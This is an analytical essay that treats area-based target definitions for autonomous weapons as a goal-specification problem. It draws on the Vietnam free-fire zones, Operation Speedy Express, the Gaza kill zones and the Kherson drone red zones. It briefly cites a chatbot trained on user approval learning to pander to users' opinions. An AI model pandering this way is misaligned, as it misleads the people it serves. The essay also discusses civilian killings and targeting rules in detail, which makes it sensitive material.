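# Area-based target definitions as a goal-specification problem for autonomous weapons

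## What does it mean to define a target by area?

An area-based target definition is an instruction that makes location inside a boundary the whole or main test of what counts as a target. Armed forces often give soldiers such instructions by drawing an area on a map, with an order such as "engage vehicles inside this square until noon". The free-fire zones of the Vietnam War relied on definitions of this kind, and minefields still do, with mines rather than soldiers striking the targets. These definitions matter again because armed forces are giving weapons more freedom to find and strike targets without anyone approving each shot, and people have to settle the instructions for such a weapon before it starts work.

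An officer who gives this order could mean any of four things, even though the wording seems clear. Suppose a bread van drives into the square at half past ten.

The officer may mean the square as a limit. Troops may fire only inside it and only until noon, and all the usual rules still apply there. A gunner who sees the van still has to work out what it is, and leave it alone if it turns out to be carrying bread.

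The officer may instead be waiving coordination. A pilot normally clears an attack with other friendly units nearby so that they don't get in each other's way, and commanders mark out areas where the pilot can shorten or skip that step. The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, a manual of military terms, calls such tools "fire support coordination measures" and says commanders use them to "facilitate the rapid engagement of targets and simultaneously provide safeguards for friendly forces". The definition does not mention civilians, which is reasonable for a tool meant to stop friendly units from hitting each other. The kill box, a three-dimensional area for attacks on surface targets, is one of these measures. ALSA's *Kill Box*, a draft manual for the American armed services, quotes an older definition of it as an area reference that "enables timely, effective coordination and control and facilitates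 rapid attacks". A waiver lets the pilot skip the radio call about the van, but it does not establish what the van is.

It is much more dangerous if the officer presumes that everyone inside the square is an enemy, as American forces often did in free-fire zones. The van then counts as hostile because of where it is, so the gunner doesn't have to identify anything.

Finally, the officer may want to hit the ground itself. Land can be a military target because of its position, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a hill as an example in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Troops who shell a crossroads to keep the enemy off it are aiming at the crossroads, not the van, whose driver is a bystander. The word "vehicles" makes this an odd reading of the order, but a commander who wants a road closed might well phrase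 it that way.

All four meanings produce the same square on the map. A gunner who reads the square as a limit spares the van, while one who reads it as a presumption destroys the van. The wording does not settle which reading is right, but a human gunner can ask.

### Three rules about attacks

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how people fight wars, contains three rules that bear on the van.

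Distinction is the duty to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, bans indiscriminate attacks, including any "not directed at a specific military objective".

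Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They have to make this comparison before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

The rules on precautions in attack require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Because the duty to call off the attack continues while it is under way, the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are never sufficient precautions on their own, which is a problem for any order left running for hours after it is written.

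If an area only limits where a weapon may strike, or waives the need to coordinate strikes there, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply unchanged. If the land itself is the target, a civilian van on it becomes a matter of proportionality instead of distinction, because harm to the driver is now part of the expected harm from the attack. If everything in the area is presumed hostile, location replaces the judgment that distinction requires.

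### Weapons that find their own targets

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can, in the ICRC's wording, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", where engaging a target means applying force to it. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or weight, and it strikes when the readings match its target profile, a generalised description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

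None of this requires artificial intelligence. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that scrutinises weapons, uses the landmine as its simplest example. The target profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is anything that presses on it with more than ten kilograms of weight, and the spring under the plate is the only mechanism that tests for this. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms.

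In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) criticize what they call the "standard view", a definition wide enough to include landmines. The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both hold versions of it. Lundgren and Wood object that, read literally, it covers combat dogs and excludes broken weapons. They are more critical of the "demanding view", which reserves the term for far more sophisticated machines. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, once required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Other demanding definitions require a machine that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood argue that such a weapon would be illegal from the start, so the definition settles the debate in advance. They propose modest changes to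 the standard view, which would restrict it to machines, include broken weapons, and add further terms as the purpose requires, such as whether the weapon attacks people or objects.

For area-based definitions, it is more useful to take a broad view of autonomous weapons, one that includes both a mine and a drone that hunts lorries across a valley. The drone is far more sophisticated, but in both cases somebody set the test for a target beforehand and left the weapon to apply it.

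Sari (2026), a professor of international law, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people and machines share the task of selecting targets. An operator picks a category, say enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the system searches its zone for members of that category. Sari uses this to disagree with the ICRC about when verification must happen. The ICRC reasons that since no human acts after activation, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike which could follow, across the whole area and the whole period, would be lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can complete it before that person or object has been identified. This seems right as an account of what verifying means, because no one can verify a van that has not yet appeared. But it leaves part of the verification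 until after activation, when the machine may be the only thing monitoring the area. The ICRC's position is stricter in practice, because under it a user who cannot vouch for the lawfulness of every possible strike should not activate the weapon.

### Goals and proxies

Instructing such a weapon is a case of goal specification, the task of stating an objective so that a system that pursues it as written does what its author intended. For example, a father who wants a tidy bedroom might ask his child for a clear floor, because he can check the floor from the doorway. The child then clears it by pushing everything under the bed. The clear floor was a proxy, an easily tested property that the father used in place of the one he cared about.

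Software developers have the same problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of research priorities in AI safety, gives the example of training a chatbot to say things users approve of, which can teach it to pander to their opinions. The review separates specification, defining the behaviour people want, from validation, making sure the definition meets their needs. Engineers could prove that a weapon strikes only vehicles inside the square without anyone having asked whether those were the right targets.

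Location can be an acceptable proxy for a target when somebody has checked that the target is there. Article 36 divides weapons into those that apply force to a "where and when" and those that apply it to a "what". An ordinary artillery shell is the first kind. It lands at a particular place and time because a person has judged that the target is there. If the commander expands the place to a square kilometre and the time to a whole morning, that judgement no longer applies to most of what the order covers.

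### The sets S and T

Two sets make it possible to say exactly where a proxy goes wrong. Let S be everything that the written definition admits, and let T be everything that is a lawful target at the moment of the strike. For the opening order,

S = {x : x is a vehicle, x is inside the square, and the time is before noon}.

T has no formula that short. Whether something belongs to it depends on what the thing is, who is using it and what its destruction would achieve just then. A false inclusion is anything in S but not in T. A missed target is anything in T but not in S. One morning in an imaginary square might go like this:

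| What is there | In S? | In T? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank in the square, 10:00 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Requisitioned lorry taking soldiers to the front, 10:15 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| The same lorry, back with its owner and full of furniture, 11:30 | Yes | No | False inclusion |
| Bread van, 10:30 | Yes | No | False inclusion |
| Enemy mortar crew on foot in the square, 10:45 | No | Yes | Missed target |
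| Enemy tank fifty metres outside the boundary, 11:00 | No | Yes | Missed target |
| Enemy tank in the square, 12:05 | No | Yes | Missed target |

The lorry left T when the army gave it back, but it stayed in S because none of the properties listed in the order had changed. An order can therefore be sound at ten and wrong by half past eleven, even if its wording stays the same.

Article 36 draws a similar pair of overlapping circles, but one of its circles consists of intended targets, whereas T consists of lawful targets. This makes a large difference when an officer presumes that everyone in the square is hostile. The officer then intends to hit everything in S, so the order contains no false inclusions when measured against that intention.

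Changes that reduce missed targets tend to increase false inclusions, and vice versa. Enlarging the square may capture a tank just outside the boundary, but also the farm next to it. Restricting the order to tracked vehicles would spare a bread van but miss a lorry carrying troops. The errors also differ in their consequences, because forces can usually attack a missed tank later, while a false inclusion may kill a family in a car.

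An autonomous weapon given the opening order would have "vehicle" as its target profile and the square as its boundary. Suppose the square holds three military vehicles and nine civilian ones. If the weapon has one warhead and strikes the first vehicle it meets, its chance of hitting a lawful target is one in four. The ICRC considers a better-specified case, a weapon meant for a particular type of military vehicle such as a troop carrier, and concludes that activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

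The sets capture distinction but not proportionality, because neither S nor T includes information about what is near a target. A tank beside a full school bus is in T, but attacking it may still be unlawful because of the people on the bus.

### Why commanders like areas

An area is easy to state, since four grid references and a time fit into one radio message. It is also easy to check. Anyone with a map or a satellite receiver can tell whether a vehicle is inside the boundary, and two people who check will nearly always agree, though they may well disagree about whether the driver is a combatant.

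Defining a target by area saves the most work in identification, because a commander can skip nearly all of the usual process. Sari describes that process for NATO's planned targets. Staff locate and describe a possible target, test the quality of the intelligence behind it, review whether it is a lawful military objective, and rank it against others. Before attacking, the crew must still obtain positive identification, which means establishing by sight, electronic sensors or other means that what they are about to attack is the target on the list. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a compressed version of the same process.

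There is also a reasonable case for defining targets by area. If a stretch of sea or desert really contains no civilians, almost everything military that S admits will be in T (the exceptions are mostly people, such as the wounded and those trying to surrender), and a boundary may describe the enemy as well as any other definition would. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, typically against missiles, radars and warships. How good an area definition is therefore depends on whether any civilians are still inside the area, which the definition itself does not specify.

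## What happened in the free-fire zones of the Vietnam War?

For years, American forces in Vietnam marked off and fired into free-fire zones, areas where they needed no further clearance to fire. Guerrillas and farmers lived side by side in this countryside. The United States and the government of South Vietnam were fighting regular troops from the North and the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas who often wore the same black cotton clothes as the peasants. Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that American troops seldom knew for certain which villages were friendly. In a free-fire zone, they could fire without finding out.

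### How the command made a zone

In March 1968 American soldiers killed about 500 villagers at My Lai. The Department of the Army (1970) reproduced the American command's directives as exhibits to its inquiry into the massacre, so the written rules are available in unusual detail.

In Directive 95-4, its June 1966 rules for air operations, the command defined a zone as an area for which a South Vietnamese province chief had given approval and where "strikes may be conducted without additional political clearance". That one approval covered every later strike in the zone, whereas elsewhere the province chief or a higher South Vietnamese authority had to approve each target that planners selected for an air strike. Porter reports in *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre* that province chiefs routinely approved zones.

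Commanders also had to decide where to put the boundary. In Directive 525-3, from October 1966, the command told them to leave out populated areas "except those in accepted VC bases", which meant places the Viet Cong had held for a long time. So a commander could include inhabited villages in a zone if they were in one of these bases.

The next step was a warning, usually by leaflet or loudspeaker. The command wanted its forces to warn people "whenever possible", as long as this didn't endanger the mission. Directive 95-4 was stricter about air attacks on villages where no ground operation was under way. It required that the inhabitants get both a warning and enough time to leave.

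Troops then moved the residents out, often to camps. The 1966 definition required only the province chief's approval, so a zone could exist before the residents had left. Simons describes a later rule, on the cards soldiers carried in their pockets, that let commanders declare a village a free-fire zone only after the civilians had gone.

After that, forces could fire. The artillery rules of January 1968, Directive 525-18, make the difference easiest to see.

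| Where the target was | What gunners needed before firing |
|---|---|
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, enemy already in contact | Normal artillery procedure |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, observer sees a clearly hostile target | No local approval |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, target not clearly hostile, or nobody watching | Approval from a local official or commander |
| Village occupied by noncombatants | An observer, a local official's approval and usually a warning |
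| Inside a zone | Neither an observer nor further approval |

By this time the official name was "specified strike zone", which Porter says replaced the original 1965 term, "free-fire zone". The new name appears in Directive 95-4 as early as June 1966, but officers kept saying "free-fire zone" over the radio and under oath.

### From a waiver to a presumption

American field manuals treat a free-fire area as a place into which weapons may fire without additional coordination. On paper, the zones in Vietnam waived coordination in much the same way. But this meant that pilots no longer had to consult an official, often the province chief, who might know that a hamlet was full of refugees. The command recognised the value of local knowledge in Directive 525-3, which stated that South Vietnamese liaison officers could help with "identification of friend from foe". When it waived clearance, it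 also removed a check on the identity of the people being fired on, and the artillery rules did not require an observer either.

South Vietnamese clearance wasn't always a good check. A veteran who had worked in brigade intelligence in the Central Highlands testified that the South Vietnamese cleared areas there without consulting the Montagnards, the highland peoples who lived in them. He said American troops then considered anything in those areas to be the enemy.

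The Toledo Blade's *Free fire situation set stage for abuses* (2003) draws on Army records about Tiger Force, an American platoon that killed unarmed villagers in 1967. At least eight officers with authority over the platoon swore to investigators that free-fire zones gave the men the right to "kill anything that moved". The Army investigated 30 war-crime cases involving the platoon, 19 of them in such zones. One platoon's crimes can't establish how common this understanding of the zones was, but the officers were mostly captains and majors, and they were describing what they took the rule to be.

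The troops could have got the idea that anyone in a free-fire zone was an enemy from General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968. He wrote in his memoirs, which Porter quotes, that once the zones existed "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant". According to The Nation (2018), Westmoreland explained the policy to Tiger Force in 1967 using colours. He said that people in relocation camps were green and safe, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army were red and could be attacked, and anyone else outside the camps was "pink", a communist sympathiser who wasn't supposed to be there.

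The reasoning seems to be that anyone who stayed after the army told everyone to leave must be on the enemy's side. Even if that were true, it would not make them lawful targets, since a civilian who sympathises with one side is still a civilian. Westmoreland's own headquarters had rejected this reasoning in Directive 525-9, an April 1967 set of rules about property and food, telling troops that people who had lived under the Viet Cong were "not necessarily hostile" and might not have chosen to live that way.

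By 1968 an officer could apply the presumption to people whom soldiers had shot at close range. Lieutenant Colonel William Guinn was the deputy adviser in the province that included My Lai, and soon after the massacre he read a South Vietnamese report that 427 people had died there. According to The Nation, he later testified that he hadn't believed the report, but that even if it were true he didn't consider the killings a war crime, because the place was a free-fire zone.

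### Why people stayed

Simons reports that illiterate peasants couldn't understand the leaflets telling them to leave, and that hurried evacuations left large numbers of civilians behind.

Others understood that they were supposed to leave but refused. When villagers in the Song Ve Valley stayed, the authorities declared the entire basin a free-fire zone, according to the Toledo Blade. Whoever drew that boundary knew people were inside it. Douglas Teeters, a former Tiger Force private, thought the villagers shouldn't have been there. "If they were civilians, what can you do?" he told the newspaper decades later.

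Farmers who left had to give up their land. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, an essay on a website about the war, lists three options for villagers: stay near their fields and risk living in a free-fire zone, join the Viet Cong and become a target in one, or move to a government area and become refugees. From a helicopter, a farmer who stayed to tend his rice looked much like someone who had stayed to fight.

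People could also end up inside a zone without moving. A former military police officer described an American base, LZ Sally, where about 200 civilians, mostly women and children, picked through the rubbish dump outside the wire. They had a right to be there until seven in the evening, when the whole area around the base became a free-fire zone.

### Operation Speedy Express

Nearly six million people lived in the Mekong Delta, a rice-growing region in the far south of Vietnam, during the war. In December 1968 the US Army's Ninth Infantry Division began a six-month offensive to break the Viet Cong's hold on the delta. In *A My Lai a Month*, Turse (2008) reconstructs the operation from Army files, interviews with officers and soldiers, and the notes of two Newsweek reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin. He writes that command policy turned wide stretches of the delta into free-fire zones.

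The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and reported 267 American deaths. It captured 748 weapons, or one for every 14.6 people it counted as enemy dead. *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, on the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration website, gives similar figures and notes that journalists questioned the ratio.

When Buckley asked why so few weapons had been captured relative to the number of people killed, the command answered that many of the dead had been unarmed guerrillas. It also confirmed that a high percentage had died at night or under fire from helicopters, when it is hard to land and search, and in the delta a rifle can easily disappear into a canal. These points are fair and probably explain some of the gap. They don't so easily explain why one of the division's ten battalions captured 40 percent of the weapons, as its second-in-command, Major Edwin Deagle, found when he analysed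 the figures. His battalion was fighting in the same delta as the others, though it may have met better-armed units.

Nobody knows how many of the dead were civilians. The Viet Cong's political organisation put the number at 3,000 for the first four months. An American official told Buckley that the number might be as high as 5,000. The US Army's inspector general estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, which may include the wounded. The command told Buckley that it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion were noncombatants.

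If the estimate of 5,000 civilian deaths is right, civilians would make up 46 percent of the claimed dead, and the other 5,899 would still outnumber the captured weapons by nearly eight to one. So the number of civilian deaths can't be worked out from the shortage of captured weapons alone. Officers may also have invented some of the reported deaths. Robert Froehlke, who became secretary of the Army in 1971, thought the body count encouraged lying and exaggeration, according to *The War Behind Me* (Nelson, 2009), an account of the Army's secret war-crimes files.

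Hospital records are better evidence in one respect, because they don't depend on anyone's claim about who was an enemy. The provincial hospital at Ben Tre, which served a small part of the delta, treated 1,882 civilians with war injuries during the operation. Buckley and Shimkin found that American firepower had caused 76 percent of those injuries. A former Viet Cong medic told the reporters that the hospital where he worked had treated at least a thousand people from four villages in early 1969.

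### Counting bodies

American commanders had trouble measuring progress in a war without a front line, so they counted the dead. In Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, Turse calls the body count the military's scorecard. The Ninth Division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, and his deputy, Colonel Ira Hunt, pressed hard for high counts. In 1970 the Army's acting general counsel asked a Vietnam veteran to review allegations about the division. The veteran wrote that if commanders tied leave and decorations to body counts, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible".

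Body counts in free-fire zones relied on the same presumption as the shooting, that everyone killed there was an enemy. If a gunner killed a farmer, the division recorded another dead guerrilla and its commander looked a little more successful. Nobody who read the totals could tell whether a division was good at finding guerrillas or was shooting farmers.

The weapons count was a partial exception, and it alerted Shimkin that something was wrong. But soldiers could fake that too. Nelson describes a sergeant in another province, Roy Bumgarner, who killed two teenage duck-herders and an irrigation worker in 1969, dropped weapons around the bodies and reported three dead enemy combatants.

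Soldiers usually looked for some sign of hostility before they fired, but the signs they relied on were poor. A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" wrote to Westmoreland and other generals about the division's practices. He called a rule to shoot anyone who ran the "number one killer". Helicopter crews would hover over a man in a field until he took fright and ran, and then shoot him, so they caused the behavior they treated as a sign of hostility. A villager from one of the worst-hit provinces independently told Buckley and Shimkin that people in the fields ran because the helicopters frightened them.

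Clothing was also an unreliable way to identify Viet Cong. Major William Taylor told Turse about a flight with Hunt during which the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Taylor asked how Hunt knew they were Viet Cong, and Hunt replied that they were wearing black pajamas. When Taylor said he thought farm workers wore those, Hunt answered, "No, not around here."

At night, crews had even less information for identifying targets. John Paul Vann, who ran American pacification efforts in the delta, found that they used early night-vision devices to shoot at any people, houses or water buffalo they could see. American forces also had "people sniffers", which could find people in the dark by detecting traces of carbon and ammonia but could not tell a guerrilla from a farmer.

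Louis Janowski, an adviser in the delta, described another set of helicopter missions in a 1970 report. If 8 percent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, he wrote, then about 8 percent of the people the helicopters killed were Viet Cong. He based this on what he saw on missions and medical evacuations, so the figure is an impression rather than a measurement. But we should expect the two percentages to match when crews target people only for being in an area.

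To protect villages, the division's artillery observers used a "population overlay" that marked inhabited places on the map. The sergeant described an observer who refused to fire on a village because it was on the overlay. The battalion commander swore at the company commander over the radio and declared that the company was in contact with the enemy, so that the observer would fire. The sergeant said there was no contact.

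Hunt denied all this in a 2006 interview, saying that the division did not fire artillery near villages and that he found it unbelievable that people would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a body count. He and Ewell had written in a 1974 book that they had not been obsessed with the count. But Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, told Turse that nobody had ever informed him of any restrictions on firing in or near villages, although the command's directive on that subject had been in force since January 1968.

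### Were the zones themselves unlawful?

The best defence of the zones is that they lifted a restriction armies don't normally face, the need for a local official's permission to shell the enemy. Charlie Company's essay argues that Vietnam was the only war in which American forces needed this political clearance, and that a free-fire zone removed only that requirement. Gary Solis, a former Marine prosecutor, told the Toledo Blade, "A free-fire zone doesn't mean a free-crime zone." The Geneva Conventions and the Army's rules of engagement still applied, so a soldier who murdered a farmer inside a zone was as guilty as one who did it anywhere else.

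The written rules offer some support for the view that the zones were lawful and that the men of Tiger Force and the helicopter crews broke the rules. Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement* reproduces a set that Senator Barry Goldwater put in the Congressional Record because he thought them absurdly strict. Troops had to order fleeing enemy soldiers to halt and, if the soldiers kept running, to aim for the legs. Shooting farmers who ran from helicopters went far beyond what these rules allowed. The command also told pilots in Directive 95-4 to try to minimise civilian casualties, and in November 1967 it reminded all American personnel that every violation of the law of war was a war crime.

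Simons disagrees, arguing that the zones were unlawful as defined because they were based on the presumption that anyone who stayed after a warning could be attacked. An army can't remove civilians' protection by declaring that an area contains no civilians. Even after a warning, it still has a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants when it attacks.

The law was less settled then than it is now. Heller and Moyn explain in *The Vietnam War and International Law* that much depended on whether the conflict was international, which depended on whether South Vietnam was a state. If the conflict was not international, almost no rules governed the fighting. Additional Protocol I, which bans indiscriminate attacks, was not adopted until 1977. The unsettled law helps the zones' defenders less than it might, because they rely on the claim that the laws of war applied inside the zones.

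Simons is right about the presumption, but he overstates how clearly the written rules contained it. The definition in Directive 95-4 covers only clearance. Porter also goes too far when he reads the exception for "accepted VC bases" to mean that the policy of humane treatment did not extend to civilians there. That reading is hard to reconcile with what the command wrote about such people six months later. The exception is still damaging, and the Army's My Lai inquiry omitted it from its summary of the directive. The exception let commanders draw zones around inhabited villages, and the artillery rules let gunners fire into zones without an observer. Batteries firing this way could not tell whether they were hitting guerrillas or civilians.

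The artillery rules also required an observer and an official's approval for fire on villages, and they made no exception for villages inside a zone. But this protection covered only villages "occupied by noncombatants". An officer who shared Westmoreland's view would conclude that a village in a zone had no noncombatants, so he would never apply the rule. The broader defense that the laws of war still applied has the same weakness, since laws that protect civilians do little good where nobody counts as one. Charlie Company's essay has this problem because its first sentence defines a free-fire zone as an area cleared of civilians, "with any remaining people assumed to be hostile forces".

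Prosecutions might have corrected the officers who thought the zones allowed them to kill anyone. Nelson traced 191 suspects in the most serious violence that Army investigators had confirmed, across the whole war and not only in the zones. Courts martial tried 52 and convicted 23. Fourteen were sentenced to confinement, and seven of them served less than a year. Turse found no record that the Army had court-martialled anyone from the Ninth Division for killing civilians during Speedy Express.

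## Do warnings and marked boundaries empty a zone of civilians?

Presuming that anyone who remains in a free-fire zone is an enemy makes sense only if civilians leave when an army tells them to and then stay away. In Vietnam many of them stayed, some because they couldn't read the leaflets. Two recent conflicts allow a better test, because investigators have interviewed survivors and counted the dead while the firing continued. In Gaza, Israeli soldiers have described shooting people who crossed lines that were often invisible on the ground. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Telegram channels linked to the Russian military published a map of the danger area and told residents to leave.

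### Kill zones and the perimeter in Gaza

Israel invaded Gaza after fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. In Haaretz's 2024 article *Israel Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza*, Israeli soldiers and defence officials described areas where troops shot anyone who entered. The army claimed to have killed 9,000 terrorists, but the soldiers and officials said many of those people were civilians who had crossed a line they could not see.

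A typical zone surrounded a position troops had taken up, usually in an abandoned house. A reserve officer from the same investigation, quoted in the Lebanese newspaper L'Orient Today, said commanders in every combat area defined such zones, and that the orders were to shoot and kill those who entered, mainly adult men, even if they were unarmed.

Haaretz later investigated the Netzarim Corridor, a strip across the middle of Gaza that Israeli troops occupied. A senior officer there said, "Anyone who enters is shot," according to Middle East Eye. Another member of his division said the zone extended "as far as a sniper can see", so a person walking towards it would have to know where the sniper was to know where the zone began.

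In one incident, soldiers fired hundreds of bullets at four unarmed people and killed three of them. They questioned the survivor and then let him go, which suggests they decided he was not a fighter. NationofChange's *Israeli soldiers enforce kill zone in Gaza* (2024), which summarises the investigation, includes the military's claim that all its operations targeted military objectives and followed approved procedures. This denial doesn't settle much, since part of the soldiers' complaint was that field commanders could now approve strikes with little oversight.

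The army made a much larger zone along Gaza's border. Even before the war, Israel had effectively barred Palestinians from coming within 300 metres of the fence, according to ACLED (2025), which tracks political violence. By December 2024, troops had widened the strip to between 800 and 1,500 metres, as The Edge Malaysia's *Israeli soldiers describe clearance of 'kill zone' on Gaza's edge* reports. They flattened homes, factories and farmland to do it.

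Breaking the Silence's *The Perimeter* (2025) collects testimony from soldiers who served in this strip. The group consists of Israeli veterans who campaign against the occupation, though it says it verifies every testimony it publishes. It found that commanders told their troops where the perimeter ran but that nothing on the ground clearly marked it. In testimony that the group gave to CNN, a sergeant in the armoured corps said the rule was to shoot to kill if a man entered, and to shoot at women and children to drive them away. He said the reservists kept asking whether anyone had told the Palestinians that the line existed, and that commanders never gave a clear answer.

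Israel says it needs the strip to prevent another attack like that of October 2023, when thousands of fighters and gunmen crossed the old 300-metre zone (The Irish Times, *Gaza's 'death zone'*, 2025). This is a serious reason for wanting a wide, empty border, and it justifies keeping people out, but it does not show that a man who walks in is attacking. ACLED counted at least 12 Palestinians killed while approaching the zone during the truce of early 2025, up to mid-February.

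### The yellow line

The October 2025 ceasefire was a fairer test, because this time there was an agreed line, marked on the ground. The ceasefire left Israel in control of 53 percent of Gaza, according to deHahn (2026), in *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation*. Israeli troops marked the edge of their territory with yellow concrete blocks and stayed east of them, while Hamas controlled a coastal strip to the west.

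The blocks had gaps between them and they did not stay where they were. Farge (2026), in *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line*, reports that the military frequently shifted them deeper into Hamas's territory. By May 2026 Israeli maps showed a restricted zone covering nearly two-thirds of Gaza. In June troops put down new blocks in eastern Gaza City, and dozens of families fled, many without their tents or belongings, according to Xinhua's *Israeli attacks, "Yellow Line" expansion force Gazans to flee homes* (2026). The danger had come to them without their taking a step. In late October the UN human rights office was still recording westward expansion and said that Israel aimed to extend its military deployment to 70 percent of the territory, as Global Issues' *UN rights office warns of deepening displacement ‘nightmare’ in Gaza* (2026) reports. (deHahn writes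 that Israel had already reached that share.)

The office verified 453 killings between the start of the ceasefire and 5 February 2026. Of these, 152 happened near the line, and the dead were 102 men, 15 women, 24 boys and 11 girls. *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians*, a statement by the UN agencies and aid organisations in the Humanitarian Country Team, gives a later count. By early April, it reports, 196 people had been killed near areas where Israeli forces were deployed, including 18 women and 43 children. Many of the 196 were reportedly moving through places with no clear marking.

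*Gaza ceasefire has not stopped Israeli 'genocidal acts', UN commission says* (Massoud, 2026) still gave the figure as 196 in late October. That is almost certainly too low now. By that month, the UN had documented 1,076 killings across Gaza since the ceasefire (WAFA, *UN documents killings of 1,076 Palestinians in Gaza since ceasefire last October*, 2026), and troops had kept moving the line.

These figures count Palestinians killed near the line, whether or not they were civilians and whether or not they were killed for being there. Some of the men may have been fighters. The 35 children in the February count probably were not, though some may have died in attacks on other people. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, told Reuters that the information raised "serious concerns" that troops were killing "presumed civilians" simply for being close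 to the line, and that these people did not appear to have threatened soldiers' lives.

Israel's military says its troops fire near the line to stop militant threats. It did not immediately comment on Sunghay's allegation. The threat is real, since militants killed four Israeli soldiers between the truce and late May, but the military's explanation leaves out what a soldier must see before deciding that someone is a threat. Israel also dismissed a broader October 2026 report by a UN commission of inquiry, which covered violations against Palestinian children, as part of a "misinformation campaign", according to Reuters' *UN inquiry says Israel kept committing genocide in Gaza after truce* (2026).

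### The red zones of Kherson

Russian forces captured Kherson in March 2022, lost it that November and withdrew across the Dnipro River. They have fired into the city from the far bank ever since. In mid-2024 their drone operators began to attack people and vehicles there in large numbers, mostly with small commercial quadcopters that they had adapted to drop explosives.

At about the same time, Telegram channels that support the Russian military or appear to belong to it posted maps of the city with some districts coloured red. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) reproduces a message, posted with many of the channels' videos, which declared that "any movement of motor vehicles will be considered a legitimate target" and advised civilians to limit their movements and leave if possible. This target definition is almost purely area-based, because S contains every moving vehicle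 in the red area, whoever is driving.

It's less clear who issued it. Human Rights Watch could not confirm who ran the channels, although one describes itself as the official channel of the Russian forces responsible for the region. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, noted that the videos could only have come from the drones' own feeds and concluded that the units carrying out the attacks, or people close to them, appeared to run the channels. So the posts are good evidence of what those units were doing, but they aren't a written order like the American directives from Vietnam.

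Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to deliberately target civilians or civilian objects in the suburb of Antonivka and the neighbouring district of Dniprovskyi. City officials told its researchers that drones had killed at least 30 civilians in Kherson and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. The commission, which covered a longer stretch of the river and a later period, cites Ukrainian prosecutors' figures of 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Both sets of figures come from Ukrainian officials, but the commission also interviewed 91 people and established where 124 of the videos had been filmed. It concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and, because the killings were widespread and systematic, murder as a crime against humanity.

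The attacks weren't limited to the marked area either. One map covered about 45.5 square kilometres, but the commission found attacks along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank. Operators struck not only vehicles but also people who were walking dogs, waiting for buses and riding bicycles, so residents who stayed out of the red area and gave up driving could still be killed.

Russia does not recognise the commission and ignored its questions about the drone attacks. It also had not replied to Human Rights Watch's letter of April 2025 by the time the organisation finished its research. Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in the same province. The commission tried to examine those claims but couldn't corroborate them, because Russia gave it neither information nor access.

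Antonivka is a rare case in which population figures show how far such a zone empties. In May 2024, just before the maps appeared, 4,570 people lived there. About 4,000 remained at the start of November, after months of posts and attacks. Another 1,700 left in November and December, after the attacks had intensified, leaving 2,300. The effect of the warnings can't be separated from that of the explosives or the shops closing. Even with all three, about half the May population was still there at the end of the year.

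Halving the number of civilians reduces the number at risk, but it makes the presumption that anyone still in the area is a soldier only slightly more reliable. If, for illustration, 200 soldiers were in Antonivka throughout, civilians would have made up 96 percent of the people there in May and 92 percent in December. In that case, an operator who relied on the presumption in December would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten.

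### Why civilians are still inside

Some people cannot leave. In Kherson, those who stayed were mainly older people with nowhere to go and people caring for relatives. Many of the victims had trouble walking and could not outrun a drone. Because of the attacks, bus drivers stopped going into much of Antonivka and taxi drivers stopped serving the dangerous areas. People posting on Telegram told residents to leave, but they also threatened taxi drivers specifically and promised to blow up any vehicle residents left in.

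People in Gaza struggle to find anywhere better to go. Most have already moved several times, and the space left to them shrinks as the line advances. Moving away from the line doesn't make them safe, either. According to ReliefWeb, the UN human rights office had recorded at least 216 Palestinians killed far from the line by 21 January 2026, mainly in attacks on shelters and homes. A family living in a tent near the blocks may reasonably have judged that the alternatives were no better.

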